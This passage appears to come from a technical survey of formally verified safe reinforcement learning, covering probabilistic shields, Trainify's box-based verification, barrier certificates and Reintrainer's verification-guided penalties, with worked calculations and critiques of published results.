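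A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, requires less knowledge of the equations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses one for a variant of model predictive shielding, in which the backup controller takes over unless the agent is very likely to be able to recover. The designer still has to supply a backup controller and an invariant set that work in the environment, even though its dynamics are assumed to be unknown. The guarantee applies only once the model is well calibrated. Feng and colleagues object that guarantees from Gaussian processes depend on smoothness assumptions that are almost impossible to check by experiment.

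### How much data it takes to unblock an action

In an environment with a finite number of states, the designer may know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. An interval Markov decision process handles this by giving each transition a range of probabilities. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the range from N recorded attempts at an action. It is the observed frequency plus or minus

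η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

where δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the range. A robust shield then assumes the worst values within the ranges.

Suppose a robot may cross an icy tile only if its chance of falling is at most 20%. The true chance is 10%, and δ is 5%. If the robot's falls match the true rate exactly, the range narrows as follows:

| Attempts | Falls | Possible chance of falling | Robust shield |
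|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0% to 40.4% | blocks the action |
| 100 | 10 | 0% to 23.6% | blocks the action |
| 200 | 20 | 0.4% to 19.6% | allows the action |
| 2,000 | 200 | 7.0% to 13.0% | allows the action |

The shield allows the action after 185 attempts, during which the robot falls about 18 times. Halving the margin between the action's fall rate and the limit quadruples the data needed, so actions close to the limit take very many attempts to clear. If the limit were 12%, the robot would need about 4,600 attempts and would fall about 460 times before the shield allowed the action, even though its fall rate was within the limit from the start.

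All the ranges in a complete model must be correct at once. If 1,000 uncertain transitions share the 5% chance of error equally, the robot needs 530 attempts for each such action instead of 185. Better statistical methods reduce these numbers somewhat. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution. For 10 falls in 100 attempts, they give a range of 4.9% to 17.6%, so the action in the example would already be available.

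If the possible transitions are also unknown, the designer has to assume a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Without this assumption, no amount of data can rule out a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet. With a minimum of 1%, an action must produce the same result 368 times in a row before the designer can rule out any other result at the same confidence level.

The experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair, with an overall confidence of 95%. On a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smaller samples left the probability ranges too wide for any shield to guarantee the required probability of staying safe. When this happens, training can't begin under the guarantee, even if a safe policy exists. With more data, a shield became possible, and the agents' rewards rose until they were close to those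 with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards early, but frequently missed the safety threshold when the samples were small or moderate. The robust shields met it throughout. Each test used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is better evidence for the robust shields' safety than the tests.

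All these samples came from a simulator, where falls do no damage. Galesloot and colleagues instead use records from a policy that is already running, such as a factory's existing controller. Their agent learns only from these records and never explores. On most of their four benchmarks, adding the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance, particularly with little data.

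### Updating the shield while the agent explores

An agent without a simulator or existing records has to collect the data itself, while the shield restricts what it can try. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* studies this problem for environments where the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. The agent learns by Q-learning, and by default the method re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still keep the risk of a violation over the next 100 timesteps to 5% or less. If no action qualifies, it allows any action within one percentage point of the safest. At the start there is no data and nearly every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly relies on this fallback, which blocks nothing if all the actions look equally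 bad.

A robust shield blocks actions the agent has hardly tried along with those known to be dangerous, which prevents the agent from collecting data that could show the untried ones are safe. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best values in each range, would allow the icy tile from the first attempt, but also many dangerous actions. The default method keeps the robust shield but turns it off on 5% of timesteps, when the agent picks any action at random. A 100-timestep episode therefore has about five unshielded actions. When the shield also applied to the random actions, the agent usually stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and on two of the five tasks it missed better ones.

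Pessimism didn't always make the final policy safer, either. In an aircraft task, the agent settled early in training on an imperfect way of avoiding the other plane. It then had plenty of data about that route and little about any other, so the shield rated that route safer and kept the agent on it.

The interval between updates had large and inconsistent effects. The table shows the final policy's reward and, in brackets, its chance of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 training runs.

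| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Getting past a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Checkpoints near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.9 (12.9%) | −10.7 (9.7%) | 78.7 (5.4%) | −2.3 (0.0%) |
| 500 | 15.0 (10.5%) | −10.5 (11.0%) | 84.8 (4.1%) | 3.0 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 14.9 (8.3%) | 5.3 (4.5%) | 57.1 (3.6%) | 8.3 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 14.7 (7.0%) | 6.1 (4.0%) | 57.9 (3.6%) | 12.9 (8.2%) |

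Updating the shield frequently worked badly in the predator task, possibly because the early shields used too little data and confined the agent to poor routes. In the sinkhole task, the benefits of frequent updates outweighed the drawbacks. In the gravity well task, an agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.9 and had a 4.5% chance of an unsafe episode. With the default adaptive shield, the agent was about as safe but earned less than half as much reward. Without a shield, it earned 30.4 and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes.

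The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In a fifth task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with risks along its 100-timestep length. When the shield looked ahead 75 timesteps or less, it let the agent choose the risky road, and 40.1% of the agent's episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked ahead 100 timesteps, the agent took the safe road.

### Black-box environments

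One can build a shield without knowing even which transitions are possible, but the guarantee is then very weak. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that records the agent's actions and their results and builds an automaton that reproduces them. The algorithm merges states that have behaved alike over a long enough sequence of steps. If driving forward at one point led to a crash, the shield can therefore block it at a similar point before the agent has tried it there.

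The shield allows actions for which there is no evidence yet, because otherwise the agent could hardly explore. It therefore prevents the agent from repeating a mistake or making a similar one, but not from making a new kind of mistake. Waga and colleagues prove safety only in the limit, after the agent has tried everything the shield allows in long enough episodes. They also assume that the result of each step depends only on the agent's action and on observable events, with no hidden randomness.

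The shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour on each of seven benchmarks, which were run 30 times each. In a car-racing game, episodes in which the car spun off the road fell by about 77%, from 180 per run. The average reward of the best policy rose from 376 to 622, and total running time increased from 2.1 to 3.5 hours. The results were much less favourable in a grid world with another robot moving at random. The shield reduced episodes with undesired behaviour by only 20%, to 5,623 per run, while running time rose from 3 minutes to 76. The final policy was also slightly less safe, avoiding undesired behaviour in 73% of test episodes compared with 80% for ordinary PPO.

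## Training on boxes of states that are split when a proof fails (Trainify)

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses verification-in-the-loop training, which checks the network against a list of properties after each round. The finished network therefore has its own proof, but the agent has no protection while it learns. Most of the methods so far put a shield between the agent and its environment and prove nothing about the network itself.

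### One action for every state in a box

Trainify makes the network easier to verify by changing its input. It first divides each state variable into intervals, which cuts the state space into boxes. The network then takes the bounds of the current box as input instead of the exact state. In mountain car, this gives the network four inputs, the lower and upper bounds of the position and velocity, instead of the usual two.

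Suppose one box covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. A car at 0.05 with velocity 0.01 and a car at 0.15 with velocity 0.002 are both in this box. The network receives the same four numbers for both cars, so it gives them the same action. The environment applies that action to the car's actual state and returns a reward as usual, so DQN and DDPG need almost no changes.

After training, the policy assigns one action to each of a finite number of boxes, and the verifier turns it into a graph. The verifier begins with the boxes that contain the starting states. For each box, it evaluates the network once to get the action, computes the range of states that this action could lead to, and draws an arrow to every box that the range touches. It repeats this for each new box until no more appear. A model checker then tests whether a given property holds on every path through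 the graph.

### One timestep of mountain car

Jin and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the box above and an acceleration of 0.001 to the right. Their equations are

next position = position + velocity

next velocity = velocity + 0.001 − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

The next position lies between 0 + 0 = 0 and 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. The cosine falls from 1 at position 0 to 0.825 at position 0.2, so the slope pulls back hardest at position 0. The lowest possible next velocity is therefore 0 + 0.001 − 0.0025 = −0.0015, and the highest is 0.02 + 0.001 − 0.0025 × 0.825 = 0.0189.

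The paper gives the velocity interval as [−0.0035, 0.0165], which does not follow from its formula. The printed numbers result from accelerating left instead of right and treating the cosine as 1 everywhere. The printed interval is not an over-approximation, because a car at 0.2 with velocity 0.02 reaches a velocity of 0.0189, which lies outside it. A verifier that used such an interval could miss an arrow and "prove" something false. The error is probably only in the illustration, since Jin and colleagues found no violations when they simulated the trained policies.

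The equations also differ slightly from Gymnasium's, which update the velocity and then add the new velocity to the position. With Gymnasium's equations, the next position lies between −0.0015 and 0.2189, so a proof for one version does not necessarily hold for the other.

### Properties that must hold on every path

Jin and colleagues write their properties in ACTL, a temporal logic for statements about all paths through a graph. "AG safe" means that every state on every path is safe. "AF goal" means that every path eventually reaches the goal, with no deadline. "A(safe U goal)" means that every path reaches the goal and stays safe until then.

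The logic cannot express "there is a path on which …", and this restriction makes the proofs valid. The graph contains every path that the modelled system can follow, but over-approximation also adds some that it cannot. A property that holds on every path in the graph therefore holds on every real path. Showing that a property holds on some path would not be enough, because that path may be one the system cannot follow.

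| Benchmark | Liveness property | Safety property |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | the car eventually passes position 0.45 | within 0.05 of position 0.2, the velocity is above 0.02 |
| Pendulum | none | the angle stays within 90 degrees of upright |
| Cartpole | none | for a set number of timesteps, the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright |
| B1 | the state eventually enters the target box | x1 and x2 stay between −1.5 and 1.5 |
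| B2 | the state eventually enters the target box | x1 and x2 stay between −1.5 and 1.5, at least until the state enters the target box |
| Tora | none | for a set number of timesteps, the cart's position and the arm's angle stay between −1.5 and 1.5 |

Some of these properties require less than the task does. The Tora controller is supposed to bring the cart and arm to rest, but its property only limits how far they can move. A pendulum that starts below the horizontal breaks its property immediately, so the proof can cover only starts in the upper half, not the swing up from the bottom.

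### Splitting the boxes that fail

When a property fails, the model checker returns the boxes where it fails. Trainify splits them into smaller boxes and trains again. This is a version of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which researchers have used since 2000 to check systems with too many states to examine individually. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) had already described networks trained on boxes for four control tasks, and suggested using counterexamples to guide training as future work.

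Splitting a box in Trainify changes the policy as well as the checker's description of the system, because the network can then give each half its own action. In ordinary model checking, the system stays the same and splitting only makes the description more precise. A split in Trainify can therefore remove a false alarm or help to correct a real fault. Trainify uses counterexamples only to decide where to split, whereas some later methods also start further training from them.

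Jin and colleagues split boxes without first checking whether the counterexample is real, because they would need to know which starting state leads to it, and that cannot be recovered from the boxes. They accept the extra rounds that skipping the check causes, and argue that the finer boxes also improve the policy.

For example, if the mountain car box has neighbours of the same size, the range of next states touches four boxes, including the original box. The graph therefore contains a path on which the car stays in this box forever and never reaches the goal. The car cannot actually do this, because everywhere in the box the slope's pull exceeds the engine's push by at least 0.00106 per timestep. The car therefore leaves the box within 19 timesteps, at the latest when it starts to roll backwards.

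To limit the number of boxes, Jin and colleagues split only along the variables that appear in the property. The goal property involves only position, so they would halve the position interval here. This can never remove the false path, because the range of next states will always touch the box it came from. A car with zero velocity keeps its position for one timestep, and no available action changes the velocity by more than 0.0035, which is small compared with the velocity interval's width of 0.02. To remove the false path with the engine pushing right, the velocity interval would have to be no wider than about 0.001. Trainify did prove that the car reaches the goal, so its velocity intervals were presumably much finer than in the illustration, at least near zero.

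There is also no proof that the loop ends. Each round retrains the whole network, so a box that passed one check may fail the next.

### Why the number of variables matters more than the size of the network

The verifier evaluates the network only once per box, to get the action. The rest of the calculation involves only the equations of motion. A larger network makes each evaluation slightly slower, but the verifier, unlike Verisig, doesn't have to analyse the network's layers.

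The number of boxes is a much bigger problem. Halving a box along every variable produces four boxes in B1 and 16 in Tora. Splitting only along the variables in the property produces just four in Tora, but may leave false paths like the one above.

For systems with many variables, Jin and colleagues can also merge boxes that differ only in variables the property doesn't mention. A proof on the smaller graph is still valid for the full one, but merging adds more false paths. For example, if the mountain car graph kept only position, a car moving right would be in the same box as one moving left at the same position. Many boxes would then have arrows in both directions, and the verifier could hardly prove that the car reaches the goal.

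### Results on the six tasks

Jin and colleagues trained ten networks on the six tasks, which gave 16 combinations of network and property. Trainify proved the property in all 16, and simulations after training found no violations. They also trained unverified baselines with the same algorithms and checked them afterwards with Verisig 2.0, which proved eight of the 16, could not handle six, and was inconclusive on two, both about reaching the target in B2. The baselines did violate these two properties, missing the target 27 and 23 times in simulation. The cartpole baseline also had 12 violations.

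Training on boxes had little effect on reward. Over 100 test episodes, Trainify's policies did slightly better than the baselines on four of the ten networks, equally well on four and slightly worse on two. The largest gain was on mountain car, where the reward rose from −116 to −112. Both losses were on B2, where the reward fell from −26 to −29 and from −24 to −27.

The table gives the times in seconds for one property per task. Trainify's times are averages per round.

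| Benchmark and network | Training, baseline | Training, Trainify | Verification, Trainify | Verification of the baseline, Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 layers of 16 | 297 | 306 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| Mountain car, 2 layers of 200 | 441 | 453 | 29.1 | 3,709 |
| Pendulum, 3 layers of 128 | 501 | 771 | 1.2 | not supported |
| Cartpole, 3 layers of 64 | 101 | 135 | 3,266 | not supported |
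| B1, 2 layers of 20 | 31 | 52 | 89 | 4.6 |
| B1, 2 layers of 100 | 41 | 32 | 66 | 28.2 |
| B2, 2 layers of 20 | 9 | 17 | 1.2 | inconclusive |
| B2, 2 layers of 100 | 11 | 9 | 1.3 | inconclusive |
| Tora, 3 layers of 100 | 217 | 402 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
| Tora, 3 layers of 200 | 239 | 495 | 1,242 | 6,829 |

The verification times support the argument about network size. Doubling the width of the Tora network increased Trainify's verification time by 10% and Verisig's more than fivefold. Trainify took longest on cartpole and Tora, the two tasks with four variables.

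Jin and colleagues say that training takes slightly longer on average because the program has to look up the box for each state. The difference is small on mountain car, at about 3%, but training took 54% longer on the pendulum and 85% longer on the smaller Tora network. Over all 16 combinations, total training time was 29% higher than for the baselines.

The claim also leaves out verification. A round of training and verification took 1,534 seconds on the smaller Tora network, seven times as long as training the baseline, and 3,401 seconds on cartpole, 34 times as long. The paper doesn't report the number of rounds, so the total time is unknown. If the smaller Tora network needed five rounds, for example, training and verifying it would have taken more than two hours, compared with under four minutes to train the baseline.

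On the other hand, the baselines' training times don't include the time needed for a proof. Training the larger mountain car network and then verifying it with Verisig took 4,150 seconds, while one round of Trainify took 482. For the larger Tora network, the times were 7,068 and 1,737 seconds. Trainify could therefore have needed up to eight rounds on mountain car and four on Tora and still been faster. On B1 it was slower even with a single round. Verification during training seems most worthwhile when the network is large and there are few variables.

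Jin and colleagues do not report timesteps or violations during training. Yang and colleagues later reran Trainify for *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) and measured its timesteps.

### Fixed boxes and linear rules

The same research group soon replaced box splitting with a fixed grid built into the first layer of the network, in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022). On seven tasks, training took between 0.8 and 7.6 seconds longer than with an ordinary network. This was an increase of up to 81%, because the shortest runs were so quick.

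Their tool, BBReach, verifies the network after training by reachability analysis. It cuts the current set of states along the grid lines, evaluates the network once for each piece and computes where each piece goes. It then merges neighbouring pieces into larger boxes, which adds some states but stops the number of pieces from growing rapidly. The computed sets also cover the time between actions, unlike Trainify's graph.

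BBReach proved that all 28 networks reached their goals without entering an unsafe region. Polar, a tool that over-approximates the network, proved this for 24. On B1, Polar took 17 seconds for a small network and 125 for a larger one, while BBReach took 46 and 43. On a single processor core, BBReach took about ten seconds for B2 and two minutes for Tora. Trainify's verification took much longer for Tora, but the tools proved different properties. Tian and colleagues warn that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

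One fixed action per box is a crude way to control a system smoothly, and it may take many small boxes to do it well. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, therefore train the network to produce a linear rule for each box. In one example, four boxes cover every B2 state with both variables between −2 and 2. When both variables are negative, the rule is

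u = −0.17 − 1.74·x1 − 1.82·x2

and when both are positive, it is

u = −0.30 − 1.90·x1 − 1.94·x2

The rules are so similar that a single linear rule might nearly be enough for B2. Verifiers can work with linear rules directly, without approximating the network, which made verification up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks. The method also handled a task with 12 variables.

### Barrier certificates

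Another approach avoids following the system step by step. A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, require that

B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state

B(next state) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(s) for every state

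where λ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. If B is zero or negative now, the third condition keeps it so at the next timestep. The states with B(s) ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant, and the proof has no horizon. The disc that contained B1's states when the control was off is a similar case, with B = x1² + x2² − 1.21. The third condition is stricter than that example needed, because it also requires B to shrink outside the disc.

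In a neural barrier certificate, B is a second neural network. Zhi and colleagues train this network in a counterexample loop like the one in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, but they don't change the policy, so their method verifies the policy after training.

Their certificates can also cover noisy sensors, but Trainify's proofs do not. Jin and colleagues did find that Trainify's policies lost reward more slowly than the baselines as they added noise, because a small error usually leaves the state in the same box. But near the edge of a box, even a tiny error can change the action.

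Zhi and colleagues tested cartpole, the pendulum, B1 and Tora. At a low noise level on cartpole and Tora, they found no ordinary certificate, even though simulation showed no failures. They found one after relaxing the third condition so that it spans two timesteps. With more noise, some simulated episodes failed, and the team instead computed bounds on the probability of staying safe. Finding a certificate for the lower bound took 280 seconds for Tora, 587 for B1, 1,942 for the pendulum and 2,319 for cartpole. Tora took less time than B1 despite having twice as many variables, so the number of variables alone does not determine the time needed.

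Other researchers train the policy and certificate together. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), joint training on an inverted pendulum produced a verified region 78 times as large as a standard method did. Most of this gain came from a stronger verifier, which gave a region 51 times as large before any training. Training the controller as well as the certificate enlarged the region by only 16% compared with training the certificate alone. This certificate limits the effect of disturbances and does not separate safe states from unsafe ones. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) extends joint training to systems with random disturbances, and produced certified controllers for four systems with a required success probability of 95%. One of its methods for training certificates is still limited to five variables.

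Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, remove the separate check. At each training step they compute guaranteed bounds on B over all the starting states and all the unsafe states. They also bound its rate of change wherever B might be zero. The training loss measures how far these bounds are from meeting the conditions, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold. To find where B might be zero, they again split the state space repeatedly, discarding every piece where it cannot be, but only the pieces near the boundary between positive and negative values need to become small. The method finds certificates for systems whose equations are already fixed, so a designer would have to train the policy first.

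## Penalties sized by how far a network is from satisfying its property (Reintrainer)

A failed proof usually gives a training algorithm little information, often just one counterexample or the result that the property does not hold. Trainify uses counterexamples to decide where to split its boxes. Reintrainer instead measures how far the network is from satisfying the property and adjusts the agent's penalties accordingly. Yang, Zheng and Chen first posted *Reinfier and Reintrainer* in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025. Their method does not change the network's structure, so it works with standard training software.

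### The training loop

Each round has three stages. In the first, the agent trains as usual with an algorithm such as DQN or DDPG, except that Reintrainer checks the recorded timesteps against the property and lowers the reward wherever the agent broke it. In the second, a verifier called Reinfier tries to prove the property. If the proof succeeds and the network has converged, training ends. If the proof fails, Reinfier measures the gap, which is how far the property must be relaxed before it holds. In the third stage, Reinfier measures the density of each input, which is how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in that input. The gap and the densities set the size of the penalties for the next round.

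A network can fail the proof even if the agent rarely breaks the property in training, because the proof also covers states the agent seldom visits. Penalties have little effect in that case, so Reintrainer adds a small number of generated counterexamples to the training data. With several properties, the designer can weight each one. Yang and colleagues found that the method works well when the total adjustment is the same order of magnitude as the task's reward.

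Reintrainer doesn't block any actions, so the agent can break the property throughout training. As with Trainify, there is no proof that the loop ever ends.

### Reinfier and an error in an earlier proof

Reinfier translates properties into a form that existing verifiers, such as Marabou and Verisig, can check. For a property that covers k timesteps, it can link k copies of the network through the environment's equations and check them as one large network. This is bounded model checking with a horizon of k. Reinfier can also use k-induction, which adds a second check that if the property has held for k timesteps in a row, starting from any state, it must hold at the next one. If both checks succeed, the property is proved for any number of timesteps. PyPI's *Reinfier*, the tool's page in the Python package index, gives a sample result of "False" at a depth of 2, with the counterexample.

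Designers write the properties in DRLP, a small language based on Python. Yang and colleagues argue that properties in a readable language are less likely to contain mistakes. They found one such mistake when they tested Reinfier on four properties from an older tool called whiRL. The properties concern Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The two tools gave the same result for three of them. The fourth property was that Aurora should not maintain or increase its sending rate forever while it is losing many packets. The whiRL team had reported a proof of this property, but Reinfier found that it was false. The whiRL team confirmed that their result was wrong, and Yang and colleagues attribute the error to an incorrect encoding of the property.

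### Searching for a breakpoint

A breakpoint is the strictest setting at which a network still satisfies a property. The property that Aurora failed covered every case in which it sends between 2 and 100 packets for each one that arrives. When Reinfier raised the lower limit, the property started to hold at 50.11, which is the breakpoint. Aurora is therefore certain to slow down eventually only if packet loss is extreme.

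A property "if P, then Q" becomes easier to satisfy if P covers fewer states or Q allows more outputs. Any network that satisfies the original property also satisfies the relaxed one. Steadily relaxing a limit in P or Q can therefore change the verification result only once, from false to true, and a binary search can find the limit at which it changes.

Suppose a pendulum's torque must stay between −1 and 1 near the upright position, but the network sometimes applies a torque of −1.6 there. The motor cannot go below −2. Reinfier first confirms that the property fails with a lower limit of −1 and holds with a lower limit of −2. With a precision of 0.1, the search might continue as follows:

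| Lower limit tested | Result | Breakpoint lies between |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | fails, with a counterexample at −1.56 | −2 and −1.56 |
| −1.78 | holds | −1.78 and −1.56 |
| −1.67 | holds | −1.67 and −1.56 |
| −1.615 | holds | −1.615 and −1.56 |

In the first row, the counterexample rules out every limit above −1.56, so the search moves to that value instead of −1.5. After the fourth test, the remaining interval is narrower than 0.1, so the search stops with a breakpoint of −1.615. The gap between the breakpoint and the required limit is 0.615.

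Each test needs a separate proof attempt, so this search takes six attempts, including the two at the ends. Searching over a second limit as well would mean repeating the whole search for each value of that limit, so Reintrainer relaxes only one. By default, this is the lower limit on the action or, if the agent chooses from a list of actions, the lower limit on the first state variable. The designer can choose a different one.

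The gap can be misleading because it is measured by moving only one limit. If the pendulum's torque also reached 1.3, no change to the lower limit would make the property hold. In mountain car, the property covers positions from −0.6 to −0.4, and the search raises the lower end. A network that fails everywhere between −0.6 and −0.5 has a gap of 0.1, while one that fails only between −0.41 and −0.4 has a gap of 0.2, the largest possible, although it fails in a much smaller region.

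### From density to a penalty

The penalty also depends on how far inside the property's region the violation occurs. Yang and colleagues reason that an agent near the edge needs only a small adjustment to leave the region, so it should receive a smaller penalty than one near the middle.

In mountain car, the region also requires a velocity between 0.03 and 0.07, and the car breaks the property by accelerating left there. For each variable, Reintrainer computes a distance that rises from 0 at the edge of the region to 1 at a middle point. If the network is equally sensitive at both ends of the position range, the middle point is −0.5. For velocity it is 0.07, because that is the environment's maximum and the car can leave the region only by slowing down. The distances d1, d2 and so on are then combined using the densities ρ1, ρ2 and so on:

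distance = √(ρ1·d1² + ρ2·d2² + …) / (ρ1 + ρ2 + …)

With both densities equal to 1, four states that Yang and colleagues discuss have these distances:

| Position | Velocity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| −0.41 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| −0.59 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Reinfier measures a density by starting at the edge of the region, moving one input slightly inwards and recording the largest change in the network's output. If the density at the lower end of the position range is three times the density at the upper end, the middle point moves from −0.5 to −0.55, closer to the more sensitive end. This shift doubles the position distance at −0.59 from 0.1 to 0.2.

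The published formula seems to undo this because it divides by the total density. The combined distance falls to 0.15 at −0.59 but stays at about 0.25 at −0.41, so the violation at the more sensitive end gets the smaller penalty. The formula also halves every penalty if the network becomes four times as sensitive to all its inputs, which is probably not what Yang and colleagues intended.

Finally, Reintrainer multiplies the distance by a factor that grows with the gap. In the pendulum experiments, this factor was

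1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 0.615 gives a factor of 0.65. The gap on the lower torque limit cannot exceed 1 because of the motor's limits, so the factor stays between 0.5 and 0.73.

### Tracing penalties back

If a property covers several timesteps, the mistake may come well before the violation. A cart that leaves its safe region at timestep 50 may have been moving too fast since timestep 40. Reintrainer therefore works backwards through each recorded trajectory before it updates the network. If F(t) is the adjustment for the state at timestep t, the traced adjustment G(t) for a property about reaching a destination is

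G(t) = λ·F(t+1) − F(t) + μ·G(t+1)

The first two terms lower the agent's reward when it moves into a bad state and restore it when it moves out. The last term applies part of each adjustment to the previous timestep. For properties about avoiding an action, the first two terms become F(t) − F(t−1)/λ, so that the penalty applies to the action taken in the bad state itself.

Suppose the agent enters a bad state at timestep 5 and leaves it immediately, so F(5) is −1 and every other F is 0. With λ at 1 and μ at 0, timestep 4 gets −1 and timestep 5 gets +1. With μ at 0.5, timesteps 2 to 5 get −0.125, −0.25, −0.5 and +1. The penalty reaches earlier actions, but the adjustments from timestep 4 onwards add up to +0.5, so an agent that has reached timestep 4 would earn slightly more by passing through the bad state than by avoiding it. A small μ limits this side effect, but little of the penalty then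 reaches the earlier timesteps.

### Whether the penalties change the best policy

Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping, and it can teach an agent the wrong task. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each step towards a goal but loses nothing for moving away may do best by walking in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward has the form

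γ·ψ(next state) − ψ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor and ψ, the potential, is any function of the state. Whatever the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, it loses when it moves back. Over a long trajectory, the extra rewards cancel out apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state. Other kinds of extra reward may change the best policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards without this form.

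Yang and colleagues use this theorem to argue that Reintrainer's penalties do not change which policy is best. Their argument requires λ to equal γ and μ to be zero, though they assume only that μ is small. It also requires F to depend on the state alone, but in mountain car, two agents in the same state get different adjustments if one accelerates left and the other right. The proof avoids this problem by considering only the case where the agent has broken the property.

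The argument also does not apply to properties that cover a single timestep. Reintrainer does not trace penalties back for these properties, so it adds the penalty directly to the reward instead of taking a difference between two states. Three of the six benchmarks have such properties.

A penalty that never changed the best policy could not make the agent give up a forbidden action that is necessary for the highest reward. It could only speed up learning or help the agent choose between equally good policies. Reintrainer can therefore satisfy a property without reducing reward only if one of the best policies already satisfies it. This may well be true of these benchmarks, since accelerating left while moving right at the bottom of the valley is rarely useful. It is less likely when the property forbids a shortcut that would earn more reward.

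### What the six proofs cover

Yang and colleagues used the same six tasks as Trainify but wrote new properties for mountain car, cartpole and pendulum.

| Benchmark | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | position is between −0.6 and −0.4 and velocity between 0.03 and 0.07 | the car does not accelerate left |
| Cartpole | cart position is between −2.4 and −2, cart velocity is at least 0, pole angle is between 0.15 and 0.21 radians and angular velocity is at least 1 | the agent pushes right |
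| Pendulum | cosine of the angle is between 0 and 1, sine between −0.1 and 0.1 and angular velocity between −0.5 and 0.5 | torque is between −1 and 1 |
| B1 | x1 starts between 0.8 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.5 and 0.6 | the state eventually has x1 between 0 and 0.2 and x2 between 0.05 and 0.3 |
| B2 | x1 and x2 both start between 0.7 and 0.9 | the state eventually has x1 between −0.3 and 0.1 and x2 between −0.35 and 0.5 |
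| Tora | x1 starts between −0.77 and −0.75, x2 between −0.45 and −0.43, x3 between 0.51 and 0.54 and x4 between −0.3 and −0.28 | x1 and x3 always stay between −1.5 and 1.5 |

The paper prints the Tora limits as "[1.50, 1.50]", which must be missing a minus sign.

The first three properties restrict only the network's action in one region of the state space. Proving them is much weaker than proving that the whole trajectory is safe, and some useless policies satisfy them. A mountain car that always coasts satisfies its property because it never accelerates left, but it never reaches the top. An agent that always pushes the cart right satisfies the cartpole property while the pole falls over. A pendulum policy that applies no torque satisfies its property but never swings the pendulum up. Only the rewards, not the proofs, show that Reintrainer's policies learned their tasks.

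The pendulum property is also stricter than it needs to be. If the sine of an angle is between −0.1 and 0.1 and its cosine is positive, the cosine must be at least 0.995. The property covers cosines down to 0, so nearly all of its inputs are impossible. A network could fail the proof because of its output for one of these impossible inputs, and penalties from real experience could not correct this directly.

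The properties for B1, B2 and Tora do cover trajectories, but Yang and colleagues say Reinfier cannot handle random or unknown dynamics for such properties without further modelling. They also expect reward shaping to work less well for complicated properties and suggest combining the method with constrained learning algorithms. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use barrier certificates instead in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*. They start with a controller that already performs well, then alternate between training it and verifying a certificate until the controller is provably safe.

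### Rewards and proofs

Yang and colleagues compared Reintrainer with an unverified baseline and with Trainify. On the first three tasks they ran Trainify twice, once with its original training settings and once with the baseline's. The table gives the average reward over 100 test episodes, the standard deviation, and whether the final network satisfied the property.

| Benchmark | Reintrainer | Baseline | Trainify, original settings | Trainify, baseline's settings |
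|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −101.92 ± 7.36, proved | −103.82 ± 9.37, failed | −103.81 ± 13.21, failed | −116.21 ± 4.00, failed |
| Cartpole | 500 ± 0, proved | 500 ± 0, failed | 500 ± 0, failed | 500 ± 0, failed |
| Pendulum | −132.88 ± 85.83, proved | −142.90 ± 86.21, proved | −328.86 ± 189.71, proved | −354.52 ± 189.94, proved |
| B1 | −119.14 ± 0.99, proved | −122.00 ± 0, proved | −122.00 ± 0, proved | not run |
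| B2 | −20.77 ± 0.95, proved | −20.85 ± 0.88, proved | −23.72 ± 0.69, proved | not run |
| Tora, two networks | −50 ± 0, proved | −50 ± 0, failed | −50 ± 0, failed | not run |

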